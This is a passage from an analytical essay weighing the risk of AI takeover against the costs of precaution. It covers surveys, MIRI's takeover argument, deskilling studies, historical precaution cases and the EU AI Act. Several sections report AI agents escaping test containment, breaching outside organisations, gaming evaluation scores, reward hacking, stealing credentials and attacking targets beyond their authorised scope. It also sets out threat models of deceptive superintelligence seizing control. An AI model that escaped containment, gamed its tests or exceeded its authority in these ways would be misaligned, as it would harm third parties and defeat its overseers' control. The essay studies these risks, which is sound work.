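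About nine in ten of the people invited did not respond, so their views are unknown. If all of them would have answered below 10%, about 4% of everyone invited would have answered 10% or more. If all of them would have answered 10% or more, that share would be about 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who find the subject important may be more willing to spend time on it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underestimate how robust the method is. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, since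 those companies publish less than they used to.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, the narrower question of how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026.

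| Respondents | Harm | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
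| AI researchers, 2026 (Cybernews) | A catastrophe caused by AI | End of the century | Over 40% of them said at least 10% |

The superforecasters built their record mainly on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it may not carry over to long-term forecasts about AI. They have also been wrong about AI in the short term. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached it in July 2025. Underestimating AI's progress in mathematics doesn't show that either group underestimated the danger of extinction, but it is a reason not to assume that the low estimates are the more reliable ones.

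The spread within each group matters as much as the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey gave a probability of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, but researchers who disagree widely about the probability can still largely agree about policy. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold for restriction is 1%, and about three-quarters of the respondents are at or above it. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10%, and the respondents divide almost evenly.

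They divide similarly when asked directly about policy. In 2024, 34% said faster global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said slower development, and 29% said the current pace.

### What a figure of 10% can show

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that Hubinger was giving his personal view, considered the risk from existing models low, and said researchers had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

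The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). In a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviewers admit they found people through their own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

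These people know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't. However, people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so their fear is partly a reason they took the job rather than a result of it. The audience at a Harvard event about existential risk shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Its members gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began.

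Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against past outcomes, the way a weather forecaster can compare hundreds of predictions of a 10% chance of rain with the days on which it rained. The figures in the surveys also seem to depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like much the same thing, the date was 2098. If wording can move a forecast by 56 years, it can probably move an estimate of extinction from 5% to 10%.

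Agreement is also weaker evidence when people draw on the same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and they disagreed far less than the human researchers did. But language models learn from much of the same text, some of which discusses these surveys, so their agreement is little more evidence than one model's answer would be.

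A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some of the optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or strictly limit AI. It would be a mistake to drop precautions because of a low risk estimate that assumes they will be taken.

The surveys are good evidence that many specialists take the risk of extinction seriously, which supports the claim that the threat is realistic. But their probability estimates aren't reliable enough to settle a close benefit-cost calculation.

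### Why a superintelligence might destroy us

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a much higher estimate. Its research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments soon respond aggressively. This estimate is conditional, whereas the researchers in the surveys could allow for whatever governments might do.

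MIRI first claims that AI will exceed human ability. A superintelligence would also act as if it had goals, because companies want systems that can complete long projects, which requires pursuing an aim through many obstacles. MIRI thinks training would probably produce the kind of unintended goals that Bengio and colleagues describe. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it performs well, so they couldn't simply read these goals off it. If such a system were much more capable than humans, it would succeed in taking the resources they need and stopping them from interfering.

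Each step is plausible, but an estimate above 90% requires nearly all of them to be almost certain. If the conclusion depends on four independent steps, each must have a probability of about 97% for the conclusion to reach 90%. If each has a probability of 80%, the conclusion has a probability of about 41%. MIRI could fairly answer that the steps aren't independent and that humanity could lose control in more than one way.

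Commenters on MIRI's essay *The problem* questioned how AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. One suggested basing the claim on experience in narrow fields, where people usually can't compete for long once machines match them. Another replied that this would complicate the case for a takeover, because AI systems roughly as good as humans at broad skills might come first. People could then study those systems and use them to supervise stronger ones. They might also suffer smaller disasters that persuaded them to stop. Much of the gap between 90% and 10% depends on whether such a period occurs and how long it lasts.

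The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reached a more cautious conclusion in February. It found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

### The breaches of 2026

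In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them isolated, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack. Their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored so that they could game it.

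The only precedent Bengio and colleagues could cite was a failed attempt to tamper with a reward. The July breach is a much larger precedent. Hundreds of agents cooperated and used unauthorised means to pursue a high score, and the people responsible for them failed to notice. This weakens the assumption that people would notice they were losing control in time to do something about it.

But the agents were trying to do well on a test, a far narrower aim than surviving or ruling, and their hacking is not surprising because the test was a hacking task. The investigators also found gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures, and a sceptic can reasonably describe the incident as a failure of computer security. A security failure explains how the agents got out better than it explains why so many of them joined an attack. It is also only partly reassuring, because the same kind of company will build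 the test set-ups for future systems under the same pressure.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but as evidence they have the same weakness as the OpenAI case, since better-built tests might have prevented them.

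Anthropic has also produced bad behaviour on purpose, Financial Express reports, by training a model with a flawed reward system that it could exploit. In later cyber evaluations, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. The experiment supports the idea that a fault in training can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers arranged the fault.

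Companies rarely announce tests that end uneventfully, so reported breaches can't be used to calculate how often breaches happen. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a rate by running a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through repeated simulations. The Next Web reported in September that the model, without being asked to, attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If greater ability simply made models better at following instructions, the rate should have fallen. However, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off and every target was simulated, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product would do this.

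Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had evidently still not solved the problem. The decision also slightly supports the optimists, because a test found a fault and the company held the model back. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the model did something minor, such as deleting a file it should have left alone, or something much worse.

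### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Fear of a sudden loss of control grew again in November, when METR published a report on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

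Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that his view is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks in a few years.

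Outsiders can't check METR's central finding, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their permission to do this work, and one of the report's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although some employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

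Even a reliable doubling would not establish that an intelligence explosion had begun. An explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and keep doing so. Suppose that AI ability takes a year to double now. The time it takes to double ten times, or increase about a thousandfold, depends on how each doubling compares with the one before:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
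|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 years |
| 90% as long | 6.5 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 10% longer | 16 years |

METR estimated the current speed, but the table depends on how that speed changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes a related point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and can improve its ability to make further changes. That ability doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Recent progress has also depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

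Faster AI progress is a reason for concern even without an intelligence explosion. If AI advances twice as fast and safety research doesn't, people have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

### What the sceptics say

Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* replies to campaigner Andrea Miotti's proposal for an international treaty banning superintelligence. It argues that the AI takeover story is familiar because of science fiction and rejects the idea that systems such as ChatGPT are about to become runaway superintelligence, though it accepts that advanced AI needs regulation. But science fiction can no longer be the whole explanation, because agents left their test environment in July 2026.

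The sceptics' stronger argument is that present systems are far from superintelligence. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create one. In the Cybernews poll, 69.6% of researchers thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. But a breakthrough could come at any time, and a quarter of the same researchers thought AI could already improve itself with minimal human help. Confident claims about what language models can't do have also turned out to be wrong. Mother Jones describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics.

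Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction aren't falsifiable. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares unfalsifiable claims to religious arguments. She has a good case against the more moderate forecasts. If humanity built a superintelligence and survived, someone who had predicted a 10% chance of extinction would have little reason to admit a mistake, since they had also considered survival more likely. Survival would be much stronger evidence against MIRI's 90% forecast, whose odds relative to a rival forecast of 1% would fall to about a tenth of their previous value. Nobody should want to run this test, but people can safely test many of the intermediate claims, such as whether training produces unintended goals.

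Critics also ask how software would kill eight billion people. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to make a working pathogen would probably fail because it depends on so many conditions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered that a much smarter system could trick people into doing the work. Deception might give an AI access to a laboratory, but it wouldn't make the biology easier. Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt that a system only somewhat more capable than present ones could cause extinction quickly or easily. It is weaker against a system far better than the best biologists, and the two sides' underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can build one.

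Extinction is also the hardest outcome to bring about. A system that could not kill everyone might still take control of enough infrastructure that people could not remove it, and these biological difficulties would not prevent that.

### Gradual decline and lost skills

AI researchers seem to worry more about slow damage than about a takeover. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 77% considered large-scale manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern, and around 70% said the same of authoritarian control and growing inequality, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers used an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

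*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five still did, including inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. This is weaker evidence for human decline than it may seem, because the threshold for a catastrophe was low. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

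There is more direct evidence about human skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared examinations the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

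Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For every thousand patients examined without AI, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 people they would previously have diagnosed.

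This was an observational study, however, and other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Even in examinations with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. Lost skill can't easily explain a poor result when the doctors were using the tool, which suggests that something else had changed. The study is therefore a serious warning about dependence, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall AI caused.

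A school experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school to three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only their books and notes, the second also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and the third had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

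| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils seem to have used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and they learned less than those who had to work them out. The hint-giving version largely removed the harm, which suggests that skill loss depends on how people design and use AI. But it didn't measurably improve the pupils' exam results, despite their excellent practice scores.

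Neither result is close to a decline of humanity. The colonoscopy study covered a few months of one procedure, and the experiment covered a few lessons in one subject. Neither study tested whether people could recover the skill with practice. Human abilities have also declined before without humanity declining. Few people can now navigate by the stars or spin wool, and hardly anyone is worse off for it.

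For the skill losses in these findings to lead to decline, they would have to last and spread to abilities that people need to run their own institutions, with no reserve of trained people to restore them. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a further claim, that people lose influence when institutions no longer need their work. Skill studies provide little evidence on this, because people could keep all their skills and still lose their bargaining power if machines were cheaper. The evidence for the early steps is real but modest, and the case for the later ones is still mostly theory.

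### What would change people's minds

Sceptics about sudden loss of control should worry more if agents resisted correction or gathered resources in ordinary use, when nobody had told them to hack and a faulty test couldn't explain the behaviour. They should also worry more if several companies published full data showing that each round of AI-assisted research took less time than the last, even as spending levelled off. The redacted METR report can't provide that evidence.

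People who fear an AI takeover should worry less if researchers could plant hidden goals in advanced models and independent teams could reliably find them without knowing where to look. It would also be reassuring if highly capable agents did long tasks under outside supervision for a few years and almost never exceeded their authority. But this would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a deceptive system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop.

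For gradual decline, the most useful studies would follow workers for years and then take the AI away. If doctors regained their pre-AI detection rates within weeks, dependence would look like a manageable problem. It would look more serious if new doctors trained with AI never reached those rates, or if hospitals that maintained their doctors' unaided skills could not stay in business. Economists could also check whether governments become less responsive to their citizens when wages fall as a share of national income.

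Even good evidence may change people's minds less than it should. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them argue for eight weeks. Neither group changed its views much, and at the end the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the most important short-term questions they identified was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned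 group gave 40%.

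## What precaution cost and saved with earlier technologies

The history of earlier technologies can't settle what superintelligence would do, but unlike forecasts, it includes some known results. Officials had to decide whether to act on incomplete warnings, and researchers have since estimated how many people died or lost out because of those decisions. Supporters of precaution cite cases in which governments acted too late, while critics cite cases in which they acted too early or too harshly.

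### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Gee and Greenberg write that nobody checked the patient's claim, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons* report. In 1906 Murray told a government inquiry that factories were now taking more care over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

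By 1930 a British government study had found scarred lungs in 66% of the workers it examined who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until 1998. When Gee and Greenberg wrote, researchers expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years.

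The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease, compared with the 52,600 cases that the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so the estimate may be high. Asbestos was useful for insulating boilers and slowing fires, but some American oil refineries were already using mineral wool instead in the 1940s.

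By 1965, however, the danger was no longer in serious doubt. A ban that year would have been a response to a known hazard, so the Dutch figure is little help in judging whether to act on weak evidence. Britain's options in 1898 and 1906 are a better test of precaution. Tracing the patient's nine colleagues and keeping the mortality statistics that Deane wanted would have cost very little and might have brought the dust rules forward by decades.

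### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Asbestos shows that an early warning can be right, but not how often early warnings are right. The first *Late lessons* report doesn't show how often they are right either, because it had no chapters on warnings that turned out to be wrong. The European Environment Agency asked experts on particular hazards to date the early warnings and describe how people responded. The editors also invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, but found none of the suggestions suitable.

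Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 report. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had taken action and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the suspected danger did not exist. The numbers below come from the end of the chapter, where they list the cases by category.

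| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

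Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a leaf disease returned as severely as the year before. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Their numbers don't support so firm a conclusion. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the share of genuine false alarms would rise from 5% to 41%. The 88 cases were also drawn from complaints. To learn how often precaution is mistaken, someone would have to list every precautionary measure, including those nobody complained about, and find out how each turned out.

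The classification is also open to dispute. The "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the review, Cox (2007) thought testing the record of precaution was an excellent idea, but objected that the reviewers had used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

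Some items on the list show how a successful precaution can look like a false alarm. Critics included the destruction of the ozone layer, although governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases responsible. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) credit this action with preventing 20 million skin cancers, a figure they attribute to the United Nations Environment Programme, but nobody can identify the people who would have had those cancers.

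Acting on a false alarm can also be reasonable. In early 1976 a new strain of flu, resembling the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at an American army base. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after finding that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among vaccinated people. Including lawsuits, the programme cost roughly $220 million.

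But the flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its financial cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Ford's advisers could reasonably have put it higher. One of them suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have kept the choice open, but the head of the disease control agency thought it would then take too long to distribute.

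### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm leaves out cases where a regulator is right that a technology is dangerous but does more harm by restricting it. They don't count the American halt in building nuclear power stations as a false alarm, because accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers and economic troubles did much to cause the halt. But a country that closes working reactors has to get its electricity from somewhere else.

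After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people used as prices rose, and how many more died in cold weather. It estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population.

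In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from higher electricity prices with the accident's toll, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The deaths from higher prices exceed that total only if the estimate for the cities also holds for the rest of the country, where it would imply roughly 4,600 deaths. The abstract of the 2019 paper nevertheless states that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), is milder and describes the deaths as an unintended effect.

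The shutdown could save lives only by preventing further accidents, so the deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths from those accidents, not with the deaths from Fukushima. On the national estimate, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to save as many lives as it took. That seems very unlikely, so the argument against a long shutdown still holds. A brief shutdown to check whether other reactors had the same weaknesses is easier to defend. Most of the deaths from the accident came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution.

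Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity soon after Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations and a machine-learning model to estimate what each station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity filled most of the gap. In the 2019 working paper, they estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out's total cost was $12 billion a year, far more than even high estimates of the savings from fewer accidents and less waste. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

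The economists did not observe these 1,100 deaths directly but estimated them by combining a pollution model with other researchers' estimates of how deadly pollution is. The monetary total depends heavily on the value they gave to each life. The figure also describes a period when coal was the main substitute, and it should shrink as wind and solar power replace coal. Even if the true number of deaths were half as large, the policy would have needed to prevent a serious accident every few years to be justified.

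### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but for the next two decades no country let farmers grow it commercially.

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the effects of India's delay in approving Golden Rice. Using the idea of option value, they calculated that the government must have perceived the costs of approval as at least $199 million a year for waiting to make sense. They also estimated that the delay had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life over about a decade.

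This estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the rice was ready. The first version contained very little beta-carotene. A 2005 version contained much more, but breeders had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted, and one line had disappointing yields in field trials. The anthropologist Glenn Stone has argued that these difficulties explain more of the delay than the campaigners do. Strict rules may also have slowed the breeding, so the effects of regulation and technical problems are hard to separate. The 1.4 million figure is best read as what India might have lost if regulation had been the only obstacle.

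Evidence from the Philippines is clearer. The government approved cultivation in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit because scientists disagreed about the risks, and ordered a halt until the government agencies involved supplied proof of safety. The court applied the strong version of the precautionary principle to a crop whose suspected harms are mostly local and which officials could stop distributing if a problem appeared. Meanwhile, the delay harms children who lack vitamin A.

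### The pause on recombinant DNA

Genetic modification itself began with a much shorter delay. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

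About 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The scientists agreed that most of the paused research could resume if each experiment had safeguards that matched its estimated danger. These ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, remained off limits. The general pause had lasted about seven months.

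The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as research continued without a disaster. By 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. The fear was probably exaggerated. Good containment might explain the lack of accidents in the first years, but it can't easily explain why nothing went wrong after the rules were relaxed. The precautions delayed some experiments by a few months and required several years of extra laboratory work.

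The pause was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and hardly any company had a product to lose. Many of the scientists who had to stop were themselves worried. Berg's letter named particular experiments and called for a meeting to decide what to do next, so nobody had to accept an open-ended ban. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda, which probably made agreement easier. Berg later wrote that a similar meeting would be harder to hold in a field where many scientists work for companies, as most scientists building the largest AI models do.

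### What carries over to AI

None of these technologies threatened to kill everyone. Asbestos caused by far the most deaths, and governments could still ban it. Japan has restarted some of its reactors, and India can still approve Golden Rice. The deaths these decisions caused can't be undone, but societies survived to correct the mistake. An average of such cases can't show how cautious to be about a mistake nobody would survive.

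Gee and Greenberg describe an error they call the "pensioners' party fallacy". When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. The workers took this as evidence that the factory was safe, without accounting for the colleagues whom asbestos had killed.

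Human history has the same bias in an extreme form. A technology that killed everyone would have left nobody to write a case study, so Hansen and Tickner's list could contain only mistakes that humanity survived. A factory inspector can correct the bias by counting the dead, as Deane proposed, but nobody can do this for humanity because there are no other humanities to compare with ours. The record would also omit fatal excesses of caution, such as a civilisation that died out because it refused the one technology that could have stopped a plague.

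This bias hides only the cases in which everyone died. If new technologies often came close to destroying humanity, we should also see many that killed a tenth of us, and we see hardly any. That is some evidence that most technologies are nowhere near that dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which, unlike earlier technologies, could act against the people trying to control it.

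The record is more useful for harms that people can survive. Germany's experience suggests that anyone proposing a ban should first ask what people will use instead. A hospital that gives up its scan-reading software goes back to radiologists, who also miss tumours. If superintelligence were banned, medicine would use more limited AI, which may be a much better substitute than coal was for nuclear power.

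Asbestos also shows why researchers should start collecting evidence early. The diseases appeared between 10 and 40 years after exposure, and by then the factories had usually become less dusty. Managers could say that the old conditions had caused the deaths and the new ones were safe, and nobody could refute them for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI products change much faster than factories did. If ten years of using AI weakens doctors' skills, the developers will be able to say that the software responsible is out of date.

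Independent researchers also need access to the evidence. In the 1960s an asbestos company refused to let the American doctor Irving Selikoff see its records, so he used trade union records and found lung disease in 339 of 392 long-serving insulation workers. Outsiders who want to check METR's report on Anthropic have no other source for its most important data, which was redacted.

The two genetic modification cases suggest how to keep a pause from doing great harm. Berg and his colleagues stopped specific experiments, and within months they had agreed on conditions that laboratories could meet. The Philippine court asked for proof of safety while scientists disagreed, but such proof may be impossible to provide if someone always disagrees. A pause on AI would do less harm if it covered particular abilities, such as self-improvement without human involvement, and if its rules listed in advance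 the test results that would end it.

But biologists could resume their work because their laboratories could contain bacteria, and they could weaken the bacteria in case the laboratory failed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, so AI developers would first have to show that they can contain what they are testing.

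## Can precaution about AI be written into law and enforced?

Biologists paused recombinant DNA research voluntarily. But the companies building the largest AI models compete for customers and investors, so most people who want them to hold back want a binding rule. Its drafters have to decide what triggers the rule, who must prove what, what it forbids and what ends it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is close to the permissive reading of the claim, under which people may build capable systems as long as they can still overrule them. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring that leads to unrelated or excessive penalties for people's past behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, if the developer manages the risks and designs the system so that a person can disregard its output or stop it. An employer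 that uses such software must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Companies don't have to follow most of these high-risk rules yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

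The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train one, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut this, so it bears part of the burden of proof. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It doesn't need permission before release, but the European Commission can fine it afterwards or make it withdraw the model.

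The Act's list of forbidden uses does not include superintelligence. A company could lawfully build one if it followed these procedures, and the Act would probably not apply if the company built it outside Europe and never offered it there.

### The 2025 statement

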